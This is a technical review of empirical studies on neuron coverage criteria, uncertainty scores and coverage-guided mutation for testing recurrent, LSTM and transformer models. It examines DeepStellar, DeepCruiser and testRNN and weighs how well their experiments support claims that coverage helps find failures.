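# Empirical evidence on coverage and fault detection in recurrent and language models

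## What coverage, failures and uncertainty mean for a text model

A coverage criterion for a neural network is a rule that divides the network's internal behaviour into units and reports the share of those units that a test suite (a set of test inputs) exercises. The idea comes from testing ordinary programs, where a tool can record which statements ran and so show which are untested. Some standards require a fixed level of coverage. For example, the space-engineering standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage for two critical levels of software, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues note in *DeepGauge* (2018).

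Statement coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because largely the same code runs for every input. The outputs of the neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, do change from input to input, so since 2017 researchers have defined coverage over neurons. They have worked mostly on image classifiers, with fewer experiments on speech and text. The practical question in those experiments is whether a test suite that exercises more of a model's internals also exposes more of its wrong answers.

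### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers

A text model works on numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes the tokens one at a time and updates a vector, called its state, at each step. In the simplest design, the new state is hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the vector for the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the previous state. W, U and b contain numbers learned in training and are the same at every step, and tanh keeps each value in the state between −1 and 1. After the last token, a final layer turns the state into an answer, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Each step rewrites the whole state, so the influence of early words tends to fade over a long sentence.

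The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that keeps a memory vector cₜ in addition to its state hₜ. It updates both using gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes each gate from the current token and the previous state, then multiplies it, entry by entry, into another vector. The forget gate fₜ scales the old memory and the input gate iₜ scales the new content gₜ, so cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ. The output gate oₜ scales what passes from the memory into the state, so hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ). If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 for twenty words, the memory barely changes, and a "not" at the start of a sentence can still affect the answer at the end.

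A transformer relates tokens to one another directly, through attention, instead of passing a state from word to word. For each token the network computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. Ren, Song and colleagues give the formula for combining them in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026): Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(q kᵀ / √dₖ) v, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. A transformer stacks many such layers, with a small feed-forward network after each attention step. BERT, a Google model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 and LLaMA produce text one token at a time, each token depending on those before it.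 These three models are typical of the transformers on which researchers have measured coverage, though all are small or old by the standards of 2026.

Before measuring coverage, a tester has to decide what counts as a neuron. A unit in a recurrent network gives a new output at every word, so "the neuron's output for this input" is ambiguous. Ma and colleagues addressed this in a footnote by unrolling the network to a certain depth and treating the whole sequence as the input. Other researchers later built criteria for recurrent networks. For transformers, Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention modules and the feed-forward networks, including the feed-forward networks' intermediate layer, but not the queries, keys and values.

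### Four coverage criteria

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage (NC) in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and NC is the share of neurons that at least one input in the suite activates. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all inputs", but the definition in words makes the intention clear.)

Ma and colleagues found this too crude and added criteria that depend on training data. They run the training set through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. Outputs within that range form the neuron's major function region, and those below or above it form two corner-case regions. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides the range into k equal sections and measures how many the test suite reaches. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) measures how many corner-case regions the suite reaches, and strong neuron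 activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper ones.

Take a network of two neurons, A and B, each with outputs between 0 and 1 on the training data. Let the threshold be 0.5 and let k be 4. Three test inputs produce these outputs:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Input 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Input 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The four criteria then give four different figures for the same suite:

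| Criterion | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| NC | activated neurons / all neurons | 2 / 2 = 100% |
| KMNC | sections reached / (k × neurons) | 3 / 8 = 37.5% |
| NBC | upper and lower regions reached / (2 × neurons) | 1 / 4 = 25% |
| SNAC | upper regions reached / neurons | 1 / 2 = 50% |

For KMNC, neuron A reaches only its lowest section, since 1.2 lies outside the range, while neuron B reaches its second and fourth. Input 3 alone is enough for full neuron coverage. A single input can also be enough on a real network. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) ran 10,000 images of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, an old classifier with 258 neurons by their count. With the threshold at 0, one image brought NC to 100%. With 1,000 sections per neuron, the full set could bring KMNC to at most 63%, and reaching that figure took 8,814 of the images.

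Input 2 falls in the same sections as input 1 and raises none of the four figures, so a tester who kept only inputs that raise coverage would discard it. But the network may classify input 1 correctly and input 2 wrongly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers of ordinary software assume inputs covering the same code either all fail or all pass. Adversarial examples break that assumption in neural networks. They are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the prediction becomes wrong while the correct label stays the same.

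### Failing inputs and faults

A failing input, or failure, is an input on which the model gives a wrong output. A fault is the underlying weakness that causes it, and one fault can cause many failures. If a sentiment classifier mishandles negation, for example, it will get "not funny", "not worth the ticket" and "I would not see it again" wrong. A tester could easily produce thousands more such sentences without learning anything new about the model. A test suite with five failures from five separate faults would be more useful to a developer than one with thousands of failures from this single fault.

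In a conventional program, a developer can usually point to a fault in the code. A network has no faulty line, so researchers have to infer faults from failures, for instance by clustering similar failing inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore regard a plain count of mispredicted inputs as misleading. Early on, Pei and colleagues warned in *DeepXplore* that searching only for failures might just turn up different manifestations of one root cause, and gave this as a reason to pursue coverage as well.

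The field's vocabulary obscures the distinction between faults and failures. For example, Feng and colleagues evaluate test orderings with a measure called Average Percentage of Fault-Detection, which counts every misclassified input as one "fault", although by the definitions above it is a failure.

### Three uncertainty scores

A tester has to record what happens inside the model to measure coverage, but needs only the model's output to compute an uncertainty score. For each input, a classifier produces one probability per label, p₁ to p_N, and the probabilities add up to 1. An uncertainty score turns them into a single number that is high when the probability is spread across several labels. Testers use this score for test prioritization, which means ordering unlabelled inputs so that people label the likely failures first.

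Some tasks have three labels, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model might give these labels the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for one pair of sentences and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for another.

| Score | Formula | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 1 − max pᵢ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.03 | 0.112 |
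| DeepGini | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.62 | 0.039 |

The DeepGini scores are 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 and 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.0394. Feng and colleagues interpret the score as the chance that two labels differ when each is drawn independently according to the model's probabilities. It is highest when all labels are equally likely, which gives two thirds for three labels. Entropy is also highest in that case, and Feng and colleagues call the two measures almost equivalent but prefer DeepGini because it needs no logarithms.

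How much the choice of score matters depends on the number of labels. With two labels, all three scores rise and fall together, so they always rank inputs in the same order and will perform identically on film reviews labelled positive or negative. With three labels, they can disagree. One minus the top probability is 0.50 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.45 for (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), so it ranks the first as more uncertain. DeepGini reverses the order, with scores of 0.50 and about 0.60.

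All three scores rate confident failures as low in uncertainty. If the model outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the answer is wrong, a tester who checks the most uncertain inputs first will reach that failure near the end, or never. A measure taken from inside the model would help most with these failures.

### How doubt arose on image models

Ma and colleagues used adversarial images to support their criteria. They took the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, used an attack algorithm to make an altered copy of each, and measured the coverage of all 20,000 together. On LeNet-4, a classifier with 148 neurons, adding images from the JSMA attack raised KMNC (with k at 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3%, NBC from 9.1% to 16.2% and SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7%. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of detecting defects.

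Li, Ma and colleagues soon challenged that reading in a short conference paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They argued from a preliminary exploration that adversarial examples lie practically everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. If so, anyone who searches for adversarial examples will find them because of the search itself, with or without coverage as a guide. For natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no correlation between the number of misclassified inputs in a test set and its coverage. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner recount this result in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) and pass on the explanation that the coverage units may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural ones, which are rare.

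*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes this, reporting results that it says falsify those initial experiments. But the results use a different measure, which compares the combinations of values present in two sets of natural data, and the paper concedes that the argument about adversarial inputs may hold for the DeepGauge criteria. It therefore offers only a limited defence of neuron coverage.

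Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, worked on a much larger scale. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and retrained each one three times with adversarial examples added to its training data, which gave 100 models. They estimated robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how strongly a change in the input can change the output, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that could alter the prediction. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was weak, for SNAC on CIFAR-10.

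Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every model trained on a given dataset, so the coverage figures differ because the models differ. The result bears on whether a model with high coverage is robust. But a tester usually has one model and wants to know which of several suites will find more failures in it, and this comparison doesn't test that. Dong and colleagues came somewhat closer to practice when they compared the gain in coverage from adding adversarial examples with the gain in robustness from retraining on such examples. They again found no positive correlation.

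### Equal size and harmless noise

DeepGauge compared 20,000 images with 10,000. The difference in size alone could account for the rise in coverage, since adding an input can cover new units but cannot reduce coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review, lists this property, monotonicity, among the core principles of coverage criteria and faults a newer criterion for lacking it. The number of failures also cannot fall as a suite grows. The larger of two suites will therefore tend to have both more coverage and more failures, even if coverage and failures are unrelated.

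Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, demonstrated the problem in one small trial. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a KMNC of 58.53% on the image classifier ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%. Adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

They then held suite size constant. For each of nine pairings of a model with a dataset, they built 500 suites for each attack method at each size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They count any input made to fool the model as adversarial, whether or not it succeeds. Suites with a larger adversarial share mostly did not have higher coverage. Over 29 combinations of model and attack, with suites of 1,000 inputs, KMNC had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with the adversarial share in 3.45%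 of cases and a negative one in 44.83%. SNAC, the best of the neuron criteria, had at least a moderate positive correlation in 17.24%.

Two of the nine pairings involved recurrent networks. Chauffeur, a driving model, combines a recurrent network with an image network. The only purely recurrent model is DeepSpeech, which handles one-second recordings of single English words. On DeepSpeech the correlation was −0.79 for NC, −0.51 for KMNC, −0.04 for NBC and 0.19 for SNAC. Suites with more adversarial recordings clearly tended to have lower NC and KMNC coverage. One small speech model is too little evidence for a conclusion about recurrent networks in general, but these results give no reason to expect coverage to work better on them than on image models.

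Comparing suites of equal size does not remove a second confound. An adversarial example differs from its seed, the original input, both because it is new and because the model gets it wrong. Any small change to an input shifts the neurons' outputs a little and may push some of them into sections that no earlier input reached. To separate the effect of novelty from that of failure, an experimenter needs label-preserving noise, meaning similar small changes after which the model still answers correctly. Suppose a suite covers 40% of a model's units. Adding 1,000 adversarial sentences raises coverage to 45%, while adding 1,000 harmless variants of the same sentences instead raises it to 44%. Novelty then accounts for four of the five added points, and at most one can be attributed to failure.

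The harmless changes also have to be about as large as the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues' results illustrate the risk of ignoring size. On ResNet-20, the correlation between SNAC and the adversarial share was 0.72 with FGSM, a fast attack that doesn't minimise its changes, but 0.14 with C&W, which does. Chen and colleagues think that FGSM's images lie further from natural ones, and may even be irrelevant to the task, so they more easily push neurons into the corner-case regions.

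Ren and colleagues build the noise control into their design for transformers. They apply various kinds of noise to a text, run the model on the results, and sort these by whether the noise caused a classification error. This works only if the noise doesn't change the correct label, which is harder to guarantee with text than with pixels. For example, deleting "hardly" from "hardly a masterpiece" makes the review favourable, so a model that changes its answer is right, but the experiment would record a failure.

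## The DeepStellar experiments on speech and digit recognition

Ma and colleagues suggested unrolling a recurrent network, which turns each step into a separate layer. Longer inputs then produce more layers, which makes it hard to compare the neuron coverage of short and long recordings. In 2019, *DeepStellar*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, instead proposed criteria based on the network's sequence of states and reported the first large test of coverage on recurrent networks.

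The DeepStellar experiments use four models, none of which takes written text as input. Two are versions of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source system for transcribing spoken sentences. Version 0.1.1 is an LSTM that reads the audio in both directions and has about 123 million parameters (numbers learned in training). Version 0.3.0 reads in one direction and has 47 million. The other two models classify MNIST digits. One is an LSTM with 81,674 parameters. The other has 61,578 and is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory vector. Both classify about 98.6% of the test images correctly. All four models are small or old by the standards of 2026.

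### Abstract states and transitions

The state of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the same list will almost never occur twice. Counting exact states would therefore be useless, and Du and colleagues group similar ones together:

1. They run training data through the network and record its state after every step. The sequence of states for one input is its trace.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the recorded states vary most. They keep the first k directions and describe each state by its k coordinates.
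3. They cut each of the k axes into m equal intervals, which divides the space into mᵏ cells. All states that fall in one cell count as one abstract state.
4. They join two cells by an abstract transition if the network ever moved from the first to the second in a single step.

A (k, m) grid has mᵏ cells. On the (3,10) grid, which has 1,000 cells, the training recordings for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 produced 595 abstract states and 13,643 transitions. On the (6,10) grid, which has a million cells, they produced 65,550 states and about 2.6 million transitions.

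Two criteria follow directly:

- Basic state coverage = abstract states that both the training data and the test suite visit / abstract states that the training data visit.
- Basic transition coverage = abstract transitions that both the training data and the test suite take / abstract transitions that the training data take.

An example in the DeepStellar paper has four abstract states, numbered 0 to 3, and six transitions: 0→1, 1→0, 1→1, 1→2, 1→3 and 3→3. A test suite containing one input with the trace 0, 1, 3, 3 would visit three of the four states (75%) and take three of the six transitions (50%). A second input with the trace 0, 1, 0 would visit no new state, but it would take the transition 1→0, raising transition coverage to 67%.

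An input that enters a cell the training data never reached does not raise either figure. A separate boundary criterion counts such cells, but in the speech experiment it never exceeded 0.2%, even with adversarial recordings in the suite. Weighted versions of the two figures give more credit for states and transitions that are common in training. On the (3,10) grid, 100 ordinary recordings were enough to reach 99.7% weighted state coverage.

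The grid cells all have the same width, regardless of where the network's states lie. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) object that a fixed grid and the reduction to a few components may lose patterns in the states. They instead use k-means clustering to form groups that follow the data. Du and colleagues had considered clustering but rejected it because it would take too much computation for large speech models. Golshanrad and Faghih tested it on smaller problems, digits and a set of eight spoken commands, so they did not test that objection. The later tool testRNN, which its developers compared with DeepStellar, again uses quantities inside the LSTM itself.

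### Adversarial speech compared with noisy speech

For the sensitivity experiment, Du and colleagues started with 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed perfectly. They used an attack that alters a recording until the model transcribes it as a command chosen by the attacker. Using 11 commands for each recording, they generated 1,100 adversarial examples in about 12 days on four graphics processors. As a control, they used 1,100 noisy versions of the same recordings, made by changing the speed or volume, filtering out high or low frequencies, or blending in noise. They then measured the coverage of the originals alone, the originals with the noisy recordings, and the originals with the adversarial ones.

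| Criterion and grid | 100 originals | With 1,100 noisy | With 1,100 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, (3,10) | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| States, (6,10) | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| States, (6,20) | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| Transitions, (3,10) | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Transitions, (6,10) | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Transitions, (6,20) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adversarial examples raise coverage on every grid, but so does noise, as the middle column shows. On the (3,10) grid, noise adds 6.6 points of state coverage and the attack adds 6.2, so state coverage does not separate the two. On the (6,10) grid, noise adds 12.3 points and the attack adds 21.7, so novelty could explain 57% of the attack's rise, leaving 9.4 points. On the (6,20) grid, novelty could explain 45% of the rise.

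Transition coverage does not follow this trend. Noise raises it 70% as much as adversarial inputs do on the (3,10) grid, 46% as much on the (6,10) grid and equally on the (6,20) grid. The last comparison is almost useless because that grid has 23 million transitions, and 1,200 recordings can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

The 9.4 points do not isolate the effect of failure either. The attack makes the model output a completely different sentence, while noise tends to make it get a few words wrong. Du and colleagues measure these errors with the word error rate, which compares the transcript with the words spoken, and suggest that the higher error rate of the adversarial recordings may explain their higher coverage.

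In a transcription model, different sentences lead to different states even when the model transcribes both correctly. Du and colleagues compare recordings of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature", whose traces clearly separate towards the end. A recording that the model transcribes as an unrelated command may therefore visit new cells simply because the output is a new sentence. Correctly transcribed recordings of other sentences would have been a useful second control, like the extra ordinary images in Chen and colleagues' trial.

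The noise control may also bias the comparison in the other direction. The noisy recordings have lower word error rates than the adversarial ones, but not necessarily zero, so some may be failing inputs too. If so, the middle column includes some effect of failure and overstates the effect of novelty.

The experiment on the digit models had no control. Du and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to 100 originals, and on the (3,10) grid the LSTM's state coverage rose from 54.6% to 81.8% and its transition coverage from 15.1% to 60.3%. The second suite is about a hundred times larger than the first, which alone could account for much of the rise. They had also made 10,000 altered images that the models still classified correctly, which would have provided the label-preserving noise needed as a control, but they left these out of the comparison because they were all benign.

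### Detecting adversarial inputs from their traces

DeepStellar's best-known figure, 97% accuracy at detecting adversarial examples, comes from using the same grid to measure how similar the traces of two inputs are. Trace similarity is the number of abstract states that both inputs visit, divided by the number that at least one of them visits. It is 1 if they visit the same states and 0 if they share none. On a (3,5) grid, the two sentences about books have a similarity of 0.71. A second version, which counts transitions instead of states, gives 0.64.

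To check an input, the detector collects reference inputs that match the model's answer. For an image that the model labels "3", these are training images of threes, from a pool of 50 per digit. For a recording, a text-to-speech engine generates the references from the model's transcript. The detector averages the trace similarity between the input and its references, and a simple classifier flags the input if the average is too low.

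Du and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random benign input. Guessing gives 50%. The best figure for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was 89.26%. For the LSTM digit model, it was 96.63% against the FGSM attack and 92–94% against two other attacks.

Each of these results is the best of 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure, and the results depend heavily on which combination is used. The (3,80) grid gave the 96.63% for digits, but exactly 50% for speech, probably because two recordings share almost no cells when the cells are very small, whether or not one recording is adversarial. Consistent with this, the correlation between state similarity and the difference in transcripts for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 weakened from −0.54 on the (6,10) grid to −0.06 on the (6,40) grid, which has nearly 16 million abstract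 states.

Good detection by trace similarity is not evidence that coverage finds failures. An input adds to a suite's coverage only if it reaches states that the suite has not reached before, whereas trace similarity measures whether the input's states are normal for the answer the model gave. For example, if the model labels an image of a 5 as "3", the image's trace may run entirely through states that other fives have already visited. The image then adds nothing to coverage, but the detector can still catch it because those states are unusual for a 3.

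The detection test also has no control inputs with added noise. The benign inputs were unaltered recordings and images from the test sets, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise altered inputs in general.

Golshanrad and Faghih later used their clusters to predict the model's errors directly, and report an AUROC above 80% on digits and spoken commands. Predicting errors is closer to what a tester wants than detecting attacks, but like attack detection, it evaluates inputs one at a time.

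### The coverage-guided generation loop

The experiment that bears most directly on coverage is the one in which it steers the search for failures. Du and colleagues ran it on the two digit models only. Their loop works as follows:

1. Put the seeds in a queue. Here these were 100 images that both models classified correctly.
2. Select an image from the queue.
3. Pick a transformation at random, with a random strength, and use it to produce several mutants of the image.
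4. Run the model on each mutant and record its trace.
5. If the model's answer is wrong, store the mutant as a failure.
6. If the answer is right and the mutant reaches a new abstract state or transition, add it to the queue, where it can later be selected and mutated again.
7. Discard every other mutant and return to step 2 until time runs out.

The loop gives each mutant the label of its seed, so people do not label the mutants. The transformations are supposed to be mild enough that this label stays correct.

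Du and colleagues compared four methods on the (3,10) grid: keeping mutants that reached new states, keeping mutants that took new transitions, random testing, and DeepTest. DeepTest is an earlier tool that unrolls the recurrent network and uses neuron coverage as its guide. Each method ran for six hours, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Failures, LSTM | Failures, GRU | State coverage, LSTM | Transition coverage, LSTM |
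|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-guided | 87,596 | 69,777 | 97.78% | 53.43% |
| Transition-guided | 41,614 | 35,228 | 97.78% | 96.43% |
| Random | 2,219 | 19,738 | 86.23% | 73.88% |
| DeepTest | 300 | 244 | 65.35% | 26.23% |

In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a shorter paper on the same tool, Du, Xie and colleagues summarise this as 3 to 40 times more adversarial examples than random testing and around 300 times more than DeepTest. Those ratios are for state guidance; with transition guidance, the advantage over random testing is about 19-fold on the LSTM and 1.8-fold on the GRU.

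The wide range comes almost entirely from the random baseline. The two digit models are about equally accurate and started from the same 100 seeds. State guidance found similar numbers of failures in both, but random testing found nine times as many in the GRU as in the LSTM, and Du and colleagues do not explain why. The main paper's abstract uses the lower figure, three times more than random testing, which seems safer to quote.

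The comparison with DeepTest is harder to interpret. DeepTest found far fewer failures than random testing did, so either neuron coverage is worse than no guide or the tools differ in some other way, such as speed. All methods had the same amount of time, but Du and colleagues do not report how many mutants each one ran. Giving each method equal time is a reasonable way to compare finished tools, since calculating coverage takes time, but it does not measure whether one method's mutants are more likely to fail than another's.

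In this table, methods with higher coverage did not reliably find more failures. On the LSTM, both guided methods reached the same state coverage, but one found twice as many failures as the other. Random testing covered more transitions than state guidance did but found a fortieth as many failures. Something else about the loop may therefore be responsible for a method's success.

### Accumulated mutations

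Step 6 is one candidate. A mutant that enters the queue can be mutated again, as can its descendants, so the changes add up. A handwritten 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still easy to read, but eighteen such rotations in the same direction turn it into a 9. If the model then outputs "9", the loop records a failure even though the model is right. Long before that point, the image will be harder to classify than anything one mild change could produce. The loop may also select for such images, since a mutant that has moved further from its seed is more likely to reach a new state.

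This could bias the comparison, depending on how the random baseline works. If random testing always mutates the 100 original images, each of its mutants is one change away from a seed, while guided mutants can be many changes away. The guided methods would then find more failures even if coverage were useless as a guide. Du and colleagues describe the baseline in the main paper only as random testing "without coverage guidance" and do not specify in either paper whether it reuses mutants.

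DeepStellar takes its mutation strategy from an earlier tool for testing image classifiers. The strategy is meant to keep the digit recognisable to a person. A limit on the total change would rule out the worst cases, such as the 6 that becomes a 9. But it would not make the comparison between guided and random mutants equal, because the guided ones could still lie near the limit while the random ones stay close to their seeds.

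The same group had raised this danger a year earlier in *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of DeepStellar for speech. They warned that people may no longer understand a recording after a series of transformations because of "accumulated distortions", so they allowed its volume, speed and clarity to change at most once each along any chain of mutants.

DeepCruiser also reports a test on 10,000 random variants of 100 seed recordings that DeepSpeech 0.3.0 had transcribed perfectly. Variants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer abstract states with their seeds. Du and colleagues took this as a reason to search for new states, but accumulated changes would also make traces differ more from the seed's, whether or not coverage guided the search. They then ran the coverage-guided loop for 12 hours, which raised state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on a (3,10)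 grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on a (3,100) grid. The average word error rate was higher with finer grids. They did no unguided run, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of coverage from that of repeated mutation.

A fairer baseline would use the same queue and keep correctly classified mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided loop. Both methods would run the same number of mutants, and the tester would report how far each failure is from its seed. The tester could then attribute any remaining advantage to coverage.

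Recent work on image classifiers suggests that the rest of the testing loop deserves as much attention as the coverage criterion. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) tested 84 setups combining seven coverage criteria, three seed-selection methods and four image datasets. Retraining a classifier on the failures raised its accuracy on other mutated images by 77.53 percentage points on average, and the choice of criterion made only a modest difference. Every setup used a coverage criterion, so these results do not show how a loop without one would have performed.

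Vekariya and colleagues found that the share of initial seeds that led to at least one failure depended heavily on how seeds were selected. With the selection strategies of two existing tools, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, it was 6.99% and 64.61%. With their own strategy, which spreads the mutations more evenly, it was 77.58%. Du and colleagues do not report this share for DeepStellar. They count the 87,596 failures that state guidance found in the LSTM as unique, but all of them descend from 100 images, an average of 876 per image.

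## LSTM tests guided by gates, memory and change over time

*Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports both the number of failures that its tool, testRNN, found and the number of distinct failing seeds, meaning seeds with at least one mutant that the model gets wrong. If ten mutants of one film review fail, that makes ten failures but only one failing seed. The seed count helps a developer who receives thousands of failures from 100 images judge whether a few of those images account for most of them.

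They also tested coverage on a model that processes text, and compared guided with unguided mutation at equal numbers of tests. Du and colleagues had done neither. The figures come from the final version of the paper, from 2021.

### Three criteria for an LSTM

DeepStellar groups whole states into grid cells, while testRNN reduces each LSTM vector it uses to one or two numbers per time step. It averages the entries of the forget gate fₜ to get f̄ₜ, which is close to 1 when the network keeps nearly all of its memory. It also adds up the positive entries of the state hₜ to get pₜ and the negative entries to get nₜ.

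Huang and colleagues rescale these numbers using the training data. For boundary and step-wise coverage, the rescaling N turns the lowest training value into 0 and the highest into 1. With the thresholds from their experiments, the criteria are:

- Boundary coverage, which looks for steps at which the network keeps unusually much of its memory. It is the share of time steps t at which at least one test input gives N(f̄ₜ) ≥ 0.8.
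- Step-wise coverage, which looks for sudden changes in the state. It is the share of time steps t at which at least one test input gives N(|pₜ − pₜ₋₁| + |nₜ − nₜ₋₁|) ≥ 0.6.
- Temporal coverage, which looks for different histories of the state. It is the number of patterns that the suite produces / 3⁵.

To find an input's pattern, testRNN computes |pₜ + nₜ| over the chosen steps, splits the resulting curve into five equal segments and averages each one. It then replaces each average with a, b or c, depending on which of three ranges it falls in. One input might give the pattern acbab, and there are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns. Each input gives exactly one pattern, so full temporal coverage requires at least 243 inputs.

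To illustrate step-wise change, suppose the state moves from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.3). The positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the negative sum from −0.2 to −0.6, so the change is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 before rescaling. Using sums loses some information, because a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) leaves the positive sum at 1.0 and so counts as no change.

Boundary and step-wise coverage have few units. The digit model reads an image row by row, and Huang and colleagues mostly measure coverage on rows 4 to 24. That gives 21 units per criterion, so covering one more row raises coverage by almost 5 percentage points.

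For text, a unit is a position in the review. The model takes 500 tokens, with padding at the start of shorter reviews, and testRNN checks positions 400 to 500. Words such as "horrible" and "fun" change the state sharply, so covering position 437 generally requires a review with such a word there. Huang and colleagues observe that these words can appear anywhere and that coverage on reviews follows no fixed pattern. A tester therefore learns very little from an uncovered position about what kind of review is missing.

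### Random and targeted mutation

Huang and colleagues tested four models:

| Model | Task | Result on test data | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 98.7% correct | Random noise on the pixels |
| IMDB | Label film reviews positive or negative | 86.2% correct | Replace words with synonyms; insert, swap or delete words at random |
| Lipophilicity | Predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat | Typical error of 0.63 | Write the same molecule with its atoms in a different order |
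| UCF101 | Name the human action in a video | 88.6% correct | Random noise on the frames |

All four are small or old by 2026 standards. The IMDB model has 213,301 parameters across an embedding layer, one LSTM layer and a final layer of 100 neurons.

A mutant counts as a failure if it lies within a fixed distance of its seed and the model gives it a different label. The distance limit restricts how far repeated mutations can move an input. For reviews, the distance is roughly the share of words changed. Huang and colleagues assume that all four kinds of edit preserve the meaning, although a random deletion could remove a "not". Rewriting a molecule cannot change the right answer, so the molecule model needs no distance limit. But it outputs a number, and Huang and colleagues do not say how much that number must change to count as a failure.

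Random mutation picks an input from the suite, changes it at random and adds the result to the suite. Targeted mutation does the same until coverage stops rising. It then picks a condition that no input has met, such as a large change at row 12, and finds the input that comes closest to meeting it. It mutates this input at random, keeps the closest mutants and repeats until one meets the condition or it reaches the limit on rounds. Both methods can mutate earlier mutants, so the comparison avoids the possible flaw in DeepStellar's random baseline.

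The figures are averages over five runs, each started from 200 seeds. The number before each arrow is for random mutation and the number after it is for targeted mutation.

| Model | Tests | Failures | Failing seeds | Average size of change | Boundary coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 | 1.180 → 1.497 | 57% → 100% | 66% → 79% |
| IMDB | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 | 0.136 → 0.103 | 84% → 100% | 77% → 82% |
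| Lipophilicity | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 | not given | 95% → 100% | 91% → 95% |
| UCF101 | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 | 1.031 → 1.251 | 82% → 100% | 31% → 66% |

Targeted mutation found more failures and more failing seeds than random mutation on every model. On MNIST it found 8% more failures but 78% more failing seeds, so the failures were spread across many more seeds. On UCF101 it found 16% more failures and 39% more failing seeds. The molecule model had almost no room for improvement, since random mutation had already produced failures from 190 of its 200 seeds.

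On IMDB, failures rose by 19% and failing seeds by 10%, or nine more reviews out of 200. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the five runs differed, so a gain of this size could be due to chance.

On MNIST and UCF101, the failures from targeted mutation are also 27% and 21% further from their seeds than those from random mutation, which could explain part of the gain. An earlier version of the experiment suggests that this distance matters. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) quotes that version's MNIST results, in which random mutation found 26 failures in 2,000 tests and targeted mutation found 63, but the average change was 1.051 for random mutation and 4.028 for targeted. In the final version, the sizes of the changes are much closer, and so are the numbers of failures.

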